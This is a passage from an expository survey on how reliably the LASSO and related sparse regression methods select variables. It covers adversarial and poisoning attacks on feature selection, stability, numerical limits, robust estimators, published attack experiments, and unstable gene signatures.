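In both cases the selected gene reaches 0.99 and the other falls just short. The solutions are unique because neither gene is an exact multiple of the other. The LASSO selects both genes only when the second outcome lies between about 0.0702 and 0.0716.

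The fitted values move by 0.002, a fifth of the change in the outcomes. In any LASSO problem with fixed measurements, the fitted values never move further than the outcomes do. This is because the fitted values are $y$ minus the residual, and the residual is the point closest to $y$ in the convex region where every $|x_j \cdot u|$ is at most $\lambda$. Subtracting from each point its closest point in a convex region never moves two points further apart. No similar bound holds for the support. In the example, someone who wanted only predictions for these patients would hardly notice the change, but a geneticist using the support to choose a gene for laboratory study would choose a different one.

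The coefficients are tiny because $\lambda$ is just below the value at which every coefficient is zero, but the swap also occurs with larger coefficients. With $\lambda = 0.5$, raising the second outcome from 0.035 to 0.107 moves a coefficient of about 0.5 from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

### When the LASSO finds the right variables

Suppose the true coefficients are non-zero for a set $S$ of $k$ variables out of $p$. The main condition for the LASSO to recover $S$ is mutual incoherence, which limits how closely the relevant variables can jointly reproduce an irrelevant one. Regress each irrelevant variable $x_j$ on the relevant ones and call the resulting coefficients $a_j$. The condition is

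$$\max_{j \notin S} \lVert a_j \rVert_1 \le 1 - \gamma, \qquad a_j = (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1} X_S^\top x_j$$

for some $\gamma > 0$, where $X_S$ contains the columns of the relevant variables.

Suppose the data have no noise and the LASSO has selected exactly the variables in $S$, with the correct signs $s$. The penalty shrinks their coefficients, which leaves the residual $r = \lambda X_S (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1} s$. Then $x_j \cdot r = \lambda\, a_j \cdot s$, which is at most $\lambda \lVert a_j \rVert_1$ in size. If $\lVert a_j \rVert_1$ is below 1, the LASSO leaves out variable $j$. But suppose an irrelevant variable $x_j$ equals $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$ plus an unrelated remainder, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and both have positive effects. Then $x_j \cdot r = 1.2\lambda$, which exceeds $\lambda$, so the LASSO cannot select exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, however many patients the study has.

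Noise uses up part of the margin $\gamma$. If only $x_1$ matters in the two-gene example, regressing $x_2$ on $x_1$ gives a coefficient of 0.99, so $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the available margin is $\lambda\gamma = 0.0099$. The second outcome of 0.07, which $x_1$ cannot explain, uses up 0.00987 of it.

*Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the classical guarantee to work from 2006. If the measurements behave like random draws that satisfy a condition such as mutual incoherence, and the true coefficients are large enough compared with the noise, the LASSO needs on the order of $k \log p$ patients. For 100 relevant genes among 20,000, that is about 990, ignoring constant factors. The method is attractive in genetics because this requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate variables. However, an analyst can't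 check mutual incoherence directly, because it depends on the true support.

### Corrupted measurements

In *A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, Maurya and Honorio (2022) studied this guarantee when the analyst has only corrupted data. In their model, the outcomes depend on the true measurements $X$, but the analyst sees $X + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the attacker's perturbation. They proved that the LASSO still recovers the support from order $k^2 \log p$ patients if the perturbations are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. If the perturbations are Gaussian, the requirement returns to order $k \log p$. In the example with 100 relevant genes, this reduces the requirement from about 99,000 patients to 990.

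The extra factor of $k$ comes from how estimation errors add up. With $n$ patients, the estimated correlation between an irrelevant variable and a relevant one is off by up to about $\sqrt{\log p / n}$. Mutual incoherence involves $k$ such errors. If they could all have the same sign, their sum would be $k\sqrt{\log p / n}$, which is small only when $n$ is well above $k^2 \log p$. Gaussian errors partly cancel, so their sum is only about $\sqrt{k \log p / n}$.

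An attacker can change which variables the LASSO selects by altering a variable that has no effect on the outcome. The LASSO excludes such a variable only because its association with the residual is below $\lambda$, and the attacker can raise that association directly. In the two-gene example with $y = (1, 0.07)$, the LASSO selects only $x_1$. Changing the first entry of $x_2$ from 0.99 to 0.991 raises $x_2 \cdot r$ from 0.98997 to 0.99096, which exceeds $\lambda$, so $x_2$ must enter the model. In the new solution, $x_2$ has a coefficient of about 0.0108 and $x_1$ has dropped out, even though the outcomes and the measurements of $x_1$ are unchanged. There are usually far more irrelevant variables than relevant ones, so an attacker has many to choose from.

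Standard attacks on prediction do not exploit this opportunity. The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, when computed at the true coefficients, moves each input according to the sign of its coefficient, so it does not change inputs whose coefficient is zero. Maurya and Honorio (2024) proved in the journal version of their paper that a few samples are enough to recover the support under deterministic attacks of this kind, which are designed to maximise the loss.

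They therefore concentrated on random perturbations that may depend on the clean data, and found that the covariance between the perturbations and the data largely determines whether an attack makes the LASSO select the wrong variables. Independent noise added to an irrelevant variable averages out as the number of patients grows, but a perturbation correlated with the relevant variables does not. If an irrelevant variable has $\lVert a_j \rVert_1 = 0.9$, adding $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$ to it can raise the sum to 1.1, and adding more patients will not bring it back below 1.

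Sample sizes of $k^2 \log p$ and $k \log p$ patients are sufficient for the LASSO, but a better method might need fewer. The 2024 version also gives a condition that any algorithm must meet to recover the support, and this condition agrees with the findings for the LASSO.

### Attackers who see the data

Chen and colleagues proved a sharper lower bound for a different attacker, who controls the true coefficients and the noise but not the measurements. The measurements are random and Gaussian, and every true coefficient must be well above the largest association between the noise and any variable. If the attacker must choose the coefficients and noise before seeing the measurements, order $k \log p$ patients are enough. An attacker who sees the measurements first can make every algorithm fail unless there are at least order $k^2$ patients, and about $k^2 \log(p/k)$ are enough.

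The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. The attacker looks for a set of about $k$ variables, with large coefficients $v$, whose combined effect $Xv$ has only a small association with each variable. Chance correlations between random columns are about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, and $k$ of them can add up to $k/\sqrt{n}$, so such vectors $v$ exist when $n$ is much smaller than $k^2$. Let $\theta$ be coefficients on different variables. The outcomes are $X\theta + Xv$ if the true coefficients are $\theta$ and the noise is $Xv$, or if the true coefficients are $\theta + v$ and there is no noise. The correct supports differ, so no method can reliably select the right one from the data.

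Only variable selection requires these extra patients. To estimate the coefficients with small Euclidean error, order $k \log p$ patients are enough, even if the attacker has seen the measurements. The gap also disappears when few variables matter. For ten relevant genes out of 20,000, $k^2$ and $k \log p$ are both about 100.

Seeing the data also helps an attacker who poisons a dataset by adding records. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, compared two such attackers. Both know the algorithm and the distribution of the data, and can add $m$ records. The size of the records' entries is limited, since a single unlimited record could have an unlimited effect. The data-oblivious attacker must choose the records without seeing the dataset, while the data-aware attacker sees it first. An attacker wins if the LASSO's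 support changes. Deng and colleagues proved that for any $m$ and any two probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, there is a Gaussian problem in which no data-oblivious attacker wins with more than the lower probability, while a data-aware attacker wins with at least the higher one.

The argument depends on variables that almost enter the model by chance. Adding a record with a 1 for variable $j$, zeros elsewhere and an outcome of 1 raises that variable's association with the residual by 1. With $m$ such records, the attacker can make the model select any variable whose association is already within $m$ of $\lambda$. Suppose there are 10,000 irrelevant variables and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being that close. The probability that at least one is close enough is over 99%, and a data-aware attacker can find it. A data-oblivious attacker who picks one variable succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts.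 Spreading the records over many variables does not help much, because it raises each one's association too little.

Deng and colleagues conclude that keeping training data secret can be a real defence, but whether it is depends on what the attacker wants. In their motivating example, a pharmaceutical company tries to make an irrelevant variable appear to contribute to a disease, to promote a particular medicine. The company needs to add one specific variable, whereas under the theorem any change in the support counts as a success. The records described above are almost optimal for adding a given variable, and an attacker can build them without knowing the dataset. Secrecy therefore mainly hides which variables are easiest to add.

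### Sparsity and stability

Some instability comes with sparsity itself. Xu and colleagues' robust-regression theorem was about fixed coefficients, but they also examined how much the fitted coefficients can change when one record is removed. A method is uniformly stable if removing any one of the $n$ records, from any dataset, changes its error on any possible new case by at most a bound that shrinks as $n$ grows. For ridge regression, the bound shrinks like $1/n$. For the LASSO, Xu and colleagues proved that no bound can be smaller than the worst error the LASSO could make with half as many variables, which does not shrink with $n$.

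The proof uses duplicated variables, such as two genes A and B with identical measurements, for which the coefficients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ are both LASSO solutions. If the data also include one patient for whom A is 0, B is 5 and the outcome is 0, the solution is $(2, 0)$, because it predicts this patient perfectly. Without this patient, $(0, 2)$ is again a solution, and it predicts an outcome of 10 for that patient. Adding thousands of ordinary patients doesn't change this, because A and B are identical in all of them.

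Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, extended the result from the LASSO to sparse algorithms in general. The conflict between sparsity and stability is narrower than the title suggests, because the argument applies only to methods that can put all the weight on one of two identical variables. The elastic net adds a small penalty on squared coefficients to the LASSO penalty, which favors an even split, since $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. The combined penalty is strongly convex, and Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, proved that strongly convex penalties give uniform stability. The elastic net still sets many coefficients to exactly zero, but it cannot choose a single representative from a group of duplicates.

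The LASSO can predict well even though it is not uniformly stable. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) points out that uniform stability is sufficient for good prediction but not necessary. The same paper cites a result showing that choosing $\lambda$ by prediction accuracy, as cross-validation does, can fail to recover the true support even when the variables are uncorrelated and nobody has tampered with the data.

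The support can be quite secure on a particular dataset. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) proves that a sparse solution is stable under small changes if every unused variable is far from entering and every non-zero coefficient is far from zero. The two-gene example has neither margin, because the unused gene is 0.00003 short of entering and the selected one has a coefficient of 0.01. Thakurta and Smith (2013), in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, gave conditions under which the LASSO is robust to small changes in the data. To protect privacy, they designed algorithms that return the usual selection whenever it is stable on the given dataset. Deng and colleagues' construction shows that the resulting guarantee against corrupted records cannot be improved for data-aware attackers.

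### Computing the support from inexact numbers

The support can also be wrong when there is no attacker and the only error is rounding. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023), in *When can you trust feature selection?*, proved that no algorithm that reads approximations of the data can compute a correct LASSO support for every input, even if it can request any finite number of digits. Randomized algorithms also cannot guarantee a success probability above one half.

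A single observation is enough to show why an algorithm can select the wrong variables. Suppose the outcome is 1 and the two variables have values $1 - h$ and 1. For small positive $h$, the LASSO selects only the second variable, because it needs a smaller coefficient for the same prediction. For small negative $h$, it selects only the first. At $h = 0$, either answer is correct. If an algorithm stops when run at $h = 0$, it has read only finitely many digits, and those digits are also valid approximations for some tiny positive and negative values of $h$. The algorithm therefore gives the same answer for all of these values, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

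Bastounis and colleagues tested the LASSO routine in MATLAB, a widely used numerical package, on this problem. They treated coefficients below 0.01 as zero. The correct answer is always the second variable alone, with a coefficient of about 0.95.

| $h$ | Computed coefficients | Variables selected |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $(0,\ 0.95)$ | second |
| $10^{-4}$ | $(0.45,\ 0.5001)$ | both |
| $10^{-5}$ | $(0.9,\ 0.05)$ | both |
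| $10^{-6}$ | $(0.945,\ 0)$ | first |

The predicted outcome stays between about 0.945 and 0.95 throughout, so prediction error would not reveal the mistake.

Their positive result uses a condition number, defined as the inverse of the distance from the data to the nearest input where the support is ambiguous. If this number is finite, their algorithm returns a correct support. The running time grows with the cube of the number of variables but only with the squared logarithm of the condition number. If the condition number is infinite, the algorithm runs forever, so it never gives a wrong answer. It can also compute an upper bound on a finite condition number. An analyst can use this bound to calculate a minimum size for any change to the data that could alter the support, whether from rounding, measurement error or an attacker.

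In the first two-gene example, changing one entry of $x_2$ by about 0.00003 is enough to make the regression select $x_2$, so the condition number is at least 33,000. This is harmless for a computer, which can use a few more digits of precision, but it is a serious problem if the numbers are laboratory measurements, which are rarely accurate to five digits.

### Recovery when some records are corrupted

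Most of the more encouraging results concern an attacker who completely controls a share $\alpha$ of the records and cannot touch the rest. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that $\alpha$ must be below one half for the true coefficients to be recoverable. An attacker who controls most of the outcomes can make them follow a different set of coefficients, and the analyst cannot tell which group is uncorrupted.

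The ordinary LASSO fails long before that. Because it uses squared error, a single extreme outcome can have unlimited influence on the fit. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2026), in *Robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model*, describe it as often inconsistent on corrupted data, meaning that it may not approach the right answer even as the sample grows. If only outcomes are corrupted, minimising absolute errors helps, because an outcome's influence then no longer depends on its distance from the prediction. Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, proved that this method tolerates any corrupted share below about 23.9% when the measurements are Gaussian. The method needs order $k \log(p/k)$ records, about as many as without corruption, but it breaks down above that share.

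*An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Sasai and Fujisawa, 2025) uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The method also allows arbitrary changes to some outcomes, and the analyst does not need to know the noise level, the number of outliers or the number of relevant variables beforehand.

Corrupted measurements are harder to handle because a record's influence on the fit also depends on the size of its measurements, so an attacker who can inflate them regains unlimited influence. According to *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (2013), methods designed only for corrupted outcomes are bound to fail here. Trying every subset of records that might be uncorrupted would work but takes exponential time. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) gave the first efficient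 algorithm that tolerates a constant fraction of arbitrarily corrupted records, whether the errors are in the measurements, the outcomes or both.

Later papers reduced the remaining error under various assumptions about the honest data:

- Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, achieved the best possible error up to a constant factor. They assume Gaussian data and a weaker attacker, who mixes in records from a distribution of their choice but cannot inspect the sample and decide which records to replace.
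- *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (2024) allows an attacker who sees the sample, as well as correlated measurements. The ratio between the largest and smallest variance in any direction must stay bounded. Its error shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\alpha}$ as the corrupted share falls, which no earlier efficient algorithm had achieved with fewer than about $p^2$ records.

These results bound the error in the coefficients, but selecting variables requires a further step. If every estimated coefficient is within $\eta$ of the truth, keeping only the estimates larger than $\eta$ recovers the support, provided that every non-zero coefficient exceeds $2\eta$. With 1% of records corrupted, and ignoring constants, non-zero coefficients must exceed 0.2 in units of the noise if the error is $\sqrt{\alpha}$, but only 0.02 if it is $\alpha$. Collecting more records does not lower these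 thresholds if the attacker's share stays the same, so weak effects remain easy to hide.

Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, study how to recover the support itself when an attacker can arbitrarily change the measurements and outcomes of a constant share of the records. Their trimmed estimator fits a sparse model while leaving out the records that the model fits worst. Finding the best set of records to leave out is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. They relax the problem and prove that every local optimum of the relaxed problem has nearly optimal error and that the method recovers the true support efficiently. The noise needs only a bounded fourth moment, which permits more extreme values than a normal distribution does, and the number of records needed grows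 with the logarithm of $p$.

None of this protects against the attack in the two-gene example, where a slight change to one entry was enough. Methods for corrupted records search for a minority that differs from the majority. An attacker who shifts every record slightly, as in Maurya and Honorio's earlier model, leaves no honest majority. The assumptions about honest data also limit how strongly variables may be correlated. Two genes with a correlation of 0.99 still have a bounded variance ratio, but it is 199, and its effect appears only in the theorems' unspecified constants.

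For measurements that satisfy no such assumption, *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) describes exactly what can still be recovered about the coefficients when an attacker may change a limited number of outcomes. Computing this is NP-hard in general, but a simple case shows what can be lost. Suppose two genes have identical measurements in all but two patients, and the attacker may change one outcome. Those two patients' outcomes imply different divisions of the effect between the genes, and either outcome could be the corrupted one. The analyst can recover the sum of the two coefficients but can't tell which gene is responsible.

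## Sparse regression in experiments and in scientific practice

Two groups of researchers have computed attacks on sparse regression in detail. One attack adds noise to the outcomes so that OSCAR no longer groups the right variables. The other alters outcomes or measurements so that the LASSO drops some variables and picks up others. Both attacks worked in experiments, but the permitted changes were often large compared with the data. Ordinary variation between samples also changes which variables a method selects, so the effect of an attack needs to be compared with chance, and these experiments mostly lack that comparison.

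### Noise that breaks up OSCAR's groups

Chen, Vinzamuri and Liu (2018), in *Is Ordered Weighted ℓ1 Regularized Regression Robust to Adversarial Perturbation?*, let an attacker choose the noise $\nu$ in the model $y = X\beta^* + \nu$, where $\beta^*$ holds the true coefficients. The analyst then fits OSCAR to the result:

$$\hat\beta(\nu) = \arg\min_\beta \; \lVert y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^p w_i |\beta|_{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 (p - i)$$

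Here $|\beta|_{(1)}$ is the largest absolute coefficient, $|\beta|_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on. This is another way to write the penalty on pairs, because the largest coefficient is the larger member of $p-1$ pairs, the next largest of $p-2$ pairs, and the smallest of none. For coefficients of 3, 2 and 1, the larger members of the three pairs are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 8$.

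The attacker looks for the noise that moves the fitted coefficients furthest from the truth:

$$\max_\nu \; \lVert \hat\beta(\nu) - \bar\beta^* \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert \nu \rVert_1}{n} \le \varepsilon$$

The vector $\bar\beta^*$ contains the true coefficients, with equal values for variables that have identical measurements. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the average absolute change per outcome.

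To improve the noise step by step, the attacker needs to know how the fitted coefficients respond to it. Chen and colleagues take this from the last step of an approximate solver. The solver computes a provisional value for each coefficient, ranks these values by size, and shrinks each towards zero by the weight that belongs to its rank. If the weight exceeds the value, the coefficient becomes zero. Changing $\nu_i$ by a small amount moves the provisional value of coefficient $j$ by $X_{ij}/\alpha$ times that amount, where $1/\alpha$ is the solver's step size. Shrinkage subtracts a constant, so a non-zero coefficient moves equally far. The attacker's objective therefore changes at the rate

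$$\frac{2}{\alpha} \sum_{j:\, \hat\beta_j \ne 0} (\hat\beta_j - \bar\beta^*_j)\, X_{ij}$$

The search starts from random noise, moves it in the direction of these rates, and then shrinks each entry slightly to keep the total small. If the final noise exceeds the budget, the search restarts with stronger shrinkage.

This calculation treats the solver's earlier steps as fixed, although they depend on the noise too. It also sums only over variables with non-zero coefficients, so the search gets no information about which excluded variables would be easy to bring into the model. A better search might do more damage with the same budget.

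Chen and colleagues tested the attack on simulated data with 100 variables, 50 observations and two groups of relevant variables. They drew the measurements from a standard normal distribution and set the attack budget $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some variables stayed in their groups, but the coefficients of others no longer matched the rest of their group, even at the smaller budgets.

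The paper presents this outcome as plots of the coefficients, without counting the misplaced variables or measuring the error. It also compares the attacked fit only with a fit to noiseless data. Random noise of the same size would also disturb 100 coefficients estimated from 50 observations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's design. Even the smallest budget can still allow a large change to one observation, because an average of 0.05 over 50 outcomes is a total of 2.5, and the attacker may apply all of it to a single outcome.

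An earlier theorem by Mário Figueiredo and Robert Nowak bounds OSCAR's expected error for noise within this budget, and the bound grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. As in LASSO theory, a bound on the coefficients' error does not prevent the groups from changing.

### Choosing which variables the LASSO keeps

The attacker in Li, Lai and Cui (2020), *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, has a more specific aim. The attacker divides the variables into a set $S$ to suppress, a set $E$ to promote and a set $U$ to leave alone, and then minimises

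$$\frac12 \Big[ \sum_{j \in S} s_j \hat\beta_j^2 \;-\; \sum_{j \in E} e_j \hat\beta_j^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} \mu_j (\hat\beta_j - \hat\beta_j^0)^2 \Big]$$

where $\hat\beta^0$ is the fit to the clean data and all the weights are positive. The last sum makes the tampering harder to notice by keeping the other coefficients where they were. One budget, $\eta_y$, limits the change to the outcomes, and another, $\eta_x$, limits the change to the measurements.

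The problem has two levels. At the upper level the attacker chooses the data, and at the lower level the analyst fits a LASSO to that data. To improve the attack, the attacker needs the derivative of the fitted coefficients with respect to every number in the dataset. The LASSO penalty makes this difficult because $|\beta_j|$ has a corner at zero. An excluded variable's coefficient stays at exactly zero under small changes to the data, so its derivative is zero and the attacker cannot use it to work out how to bring the variable into the model.

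Li and colleagues get around this by giving each coefficient a companion $u_j$ and moving the absolute value into a constraint:

$$\min_{\beta, u} \; \lVert y - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad -u_j \le \beta_j \le u_j$$

The solution is the same as before, since the smallest permitted $u_j$ is $|\beta_j|$. They then replace the constraints with an added term, $-\frac{1}{t}\sum_j \log(u_j^2 - \beta_j^2)$, which grows without limit as a coefficient approaches the edge of its permitted range. The larger $t$ is, the closer the solution comes to the LASSO's. Everything is now smooth, and differentiating the conditions for a minimum gives

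$$\frac{\partial \hat\beta}{\partial y} = (X^\top X + D)^{-1} X^\top, \qquad D_{jj} = \frac{1}{t\,(u_j^2 + \hat\beta_j^2)}$$

Without $D$, this is how ordinary least squares responds to a change in the outcomes. For a selected variable and a large $t$, $D_{jj}$ is close to zero and has little effect. For an excluded variable, $u_j$ and $\hat\beta_j$ are both tiny, so $D_{jj}$ is large and holds the coefficient near zero.

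The hold is weaker for variables that are close to entering the model. For a single variable of length 1, with $\lambda = 2$ and $t = 100$, changing the outcomes by one unit in the variable's direction moves its coefficient by about 0.01 if the variable is unrelated to the residual. The same change moves the coefficient by about 0.33 if the variable's association with the residual is 90% of what it needs to enter. The smoothed problem can therefore be used to find which excluded variables are easiest to bring in, which was not possible with the OSCAR attack.

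The attack then alternates between a step along the gradient and a correction that brings the data back within the budget. The conference version, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Feature Selection Using LASSO* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020), points out that the two-level problem is NP-hard in general. The search therefore finds a damaging change, but not necessarily the worst one. The same method works for the group LASSO, with a constraint on the length of each group's coefficient vector.

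In the first test, Li and colleagues simulated 30 observations of 50 variables, ten of them relevant. They picked one coefficient at random to suppress and another to promote. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 on the outcomes, the attack did both and left the other coefficients almost unchanged. For data generated this way, the outcome vector typically has a length of about 17 and the noise vector a length of about 1.7, so the attacker could make a change about three times as large as the noise.

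The experiments also compared different norms with the same budget of 5. The attacker's objective, which the attacker tries to minimize, was 0.0095 for $\ell_1$, $-0.42$ for $\ell_2$ and $-2.88$ for $\ell_\infty$. This order is weak evidence about which kind of attack is most dangerous, because a budget of 5 permits very different changes under each norm. Under $\ell_\infty$, every outcome could move by 5, more than the outcomes' standard deviation of about 3.2.

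A more informative comparison used the $\ell_1$ norm throughout. Changing only the measurements gave an objective of $-0.097$, changing only the outcomes gave 0.0095, and changing both, with a separate budget of 5 for each, gave $-0.23$. A budget of 5 allows an average change of about 0.003 to each of the 1,500 measurements. The comparison agrees with the theoretical result that an attacker can work directly on an irrelevant variable.

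### Gasoline, signal sources and weather

The first real dataset contains the octane ratings of 60 gasoline samples and their spectral intensities at 401 wavelengths. Li and colleagues trained a LASSO on 80% of the samples and chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. The model explained 97.9% of the variation in octane among the remaining samples ($R^2 = 0.979$). The attacker tried to suppress the coefficients of wavelengths 154 and 163, keep those of 232 and 369, and promote all the others. The coefficients of 154 and 163 shrank, two wavelengths that the LASSO had excluded entered the model, and $R^2$ on the test samples fell to 0.694.

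Li and colleagues set both budgets to 5 here but do not state the norm, which greatly affects how much the attacker can change. The octane ratings in this dataset span only about six points. If each rating could move by 5, the attacker could make almost the worst gasoline look like the best. If 5 is the total change over the 48 training samples, ratings move by only 0.1 on average.

Anyone with clean test data could also have easily noticed the attack, since the unexplained share of the variation rose from 2.1% to 30.6%. Neighbouring wavelengths have highly correlated intensities, so an attacker who only wanted to swap one for another could probably do so with much less effect on the predictions. Li and colleagues did not try this.

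In the second application, a row of 30 sensors receives signals from four sources, and a group LASSO estimates which of 50 possible directions they come from. Each group consists of the real and imaginary parts of the signal from one direction. The attacker could change each measurement by up to 1.5. The attack hid a real source at 306° and created a false one at another of the 50 directions, while the remaining estimates hardly changed.

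Li and colleagues write that the altered measurements look as if normal noise had disturbed them, but the permitted change was fifteen times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1. A typical source in this simulation has a strength of about 1.25, so an attacker allowed this much change could often remove a source by subtracting its whole signal from every sensor. Such an attack would defeat any method, because the signal would no longer be in the data.

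The weather example comes closest to the scientific use of variable selection. The researchers took six monthly variables, such as temperature and pressure, at 403 ocean locations and used them to predict the temperature in Brazil. They fitted a sparse group LASSO, which selects whole groups and also sets individual coefficients within them to zero. Each location was one group. There were 720 months of training data and 120 months of test data. (The paper dates the training data from January 1984, but 720 months ending in December 2007 begin in January 1948.)

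On clean data, the model gave most weight to a location just off the Brazilian coast. After the attack, it gave little weight to that location and a large weight to a different one chosen by the attacker. $R^2$ on the test data fell from 0.55 to 0.37, and the typical error rose from 0.53 to 0.62. The attacker could change each value by up to 0.2. The reported errors imply that the outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the attacker could shift the outcome by a quarter of a standard deviation in any month. This limit is the most modest of the three applications, but the attack assumes that the attacker can edit all 1.7 million training measurements.

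| Experiment | Budget | Size of the data |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR, simulated | Average of 0.05 to 0.3 per outcome | Measurements have standard deviation 1; no scale given for outcomes |
| LASSO, simulated | $\ell_2$ change of 5 to the outcomes | Outcomes have length 17, noise 1.7 |
| LASSO, gasoline | 5 for outcomes and 5 for intensities, no norm given | Octane ratings span about 6 points |
| Group LASSO, signal sources | 1.5 per measurement | Measurements have standard deviation 2, noise 0.1 |
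| Sparse group LASSO, weather | 0.2 per value | Outcome has standard deviation 0.8 |

### How much the attacker must know

Every attacker in these experiments sees the entire dataset and knows the method and its penalty. The OSCAR attacker also knows the true coefficients, which no analyst knows. Other experiments have tested attackers with less information, and their results differ.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) applied sparse regression to malware detection in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*. They used the LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net to separate malicious from harmless PDF files, based on how often each of 114 keywords occurred. Their attacker added records to a training set of 300 files and adjusted the added records' keyword counts by gradient steps to make the fitted model as inaccurate as possible on clean files. The attack changed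 only these counts and did not build PDF files.

To measure the effect on selection, they compared the $k$ keywords with the largest weights before and after poisoning. If the two lists share $r$ of $d$ keywords, their stability index is

$$\frac{rd - k^2}{k(d - k)}$$

Identical lists score 1, and lists that overlap only as much as expected by chance score 0. Two random lists of 30 keywords, drawn from the same 114, share about eight.

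For the LASSO, the index fell almost to zero when the attacker poisoned less than 5% of the training data, or about 15 added files. Classification error rose from 2% to 20%, but only after the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data. The elastic net's selection was about as fragile as the LASSO's. Ridge regression was less affected, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its spreading weight over more keywords.

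They conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily. Their results support a weaker claim. An index of zero shows that the original list is lost, but not that the attacker can choose what replaces it. The experiment does show that attackers sometimes do not need access to the training data. Those who computed the poisoned records from 300 other files did about as well as those who saw the real training set.

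Deng and colleagues found the opposite on genetic data. They measured how many records an attacker must add to bring one new variable into a LASSO, to accompany their theorem about attackers who cannot see the data. The attacker saw between 0% and 100% of the dataset and attacked the variable that looked easiest to add. In simulated data with 300 observations and 500,000 variables, an attacker who saw none of the data needed far more records on average than one who saw all of it.

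The pattern was similar in two gene-expression datasets, one measuring 19,993 genes in 187 smokers with and without lung cancer, and the other measuring 5,748 genes in 171 people in a heart disease study. Even with half of the data, the attacker could not identify the gene that was easiest to add. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, a much smaller share of the data was enough to help the attacker.

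The two findings are compatible because the attackers have different goals. Xiao and colleagues' attacker tries to spoil a model with 114 variables, and the relationships that matter look much the same in any sample of 300 files. Deng and colleagues' attacker looks for the gene that is easiest to add, which differs from sample to sample. Keeping a dataset secret therefore offers some protection against easy additions in gene studies, but little against an attacker who only wants to ruin the selection.

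### Unstable selection without an attacker

Cancer researchers look for a "signature", a set of genes whose activity predicts whether a patient's cancer will return. Signatures from different studies often differ even though nobody has tampered with the data. Liat Ein-Dor, Or Zuk and Eytan Domany calculated in 2006 that two breast cancer signatures would typically share half of their genes only if each study had several thousand patients. Studies at the time had a few hundred at most.

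Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets with 1,372 samples. Signatures developed independently from 600 samples each shared only 16.56% of their genes on average. Their predictions agreed far more often, reaching 94.61% agreement even when the signatures were developed from just 300 samples. *Analyses and interpretation of whole-genome gene expression from formalin-fixed paraffin-embedded tissue* gives a smaller example. A published list of 51 genes shared only four with the 1,319 genes the study had found, but it still classified 39 of the study's 51 samples correctly.

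Chance alone can produce such disagreement when many genes have similar effects. Suppose two genes have true correlations of 0.25 and 0.20 with the outcome. With 100 patients, each estimated correlation is off by about 0.1, so the weaker gene often ranks first. With 3,000 patients, the error is about 0.02, and the order becomes fairly reliable. Choosing the top 70 genes out of thousands involves many such close comparisons. *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis* also links the disagreement to genes with similar effects, citing work in which many different gene sets predicted tumour characteristics accurately. If many sets predict well, different training samples from one cohort can easily lead to different sets.

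Even the predictions can look better than they are. Researchers usually divide their patients into training and test sets only once, although many other divisions would be equally legitimate. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* describes reanalyses that repeated the whole procedure, including gene selection, over many divisions of the same data and showed that many published success rates were overoptimistic.

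Many of these signatures came from ranking genes one at a time, so they do not directly measure the LASSO's error rate, but they show how little separates a selected gene from an excluded one in real data. This also helps an attacker, because no one would be surprised if a new study failed to reproduce an old gene list.

Physics has a similar problem when researchers use sparse regression to find equations, because a wrong support gives a wrong law of motion. The best-known method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. The analyst records a system over time, estimates its rates of change, and builds a table of candidate terms such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$. A sparse regression of the rates on these terms then selects a few to form the equation. The original method does this by repeatedly fitting by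 least squares and removing terms with small coefficients.

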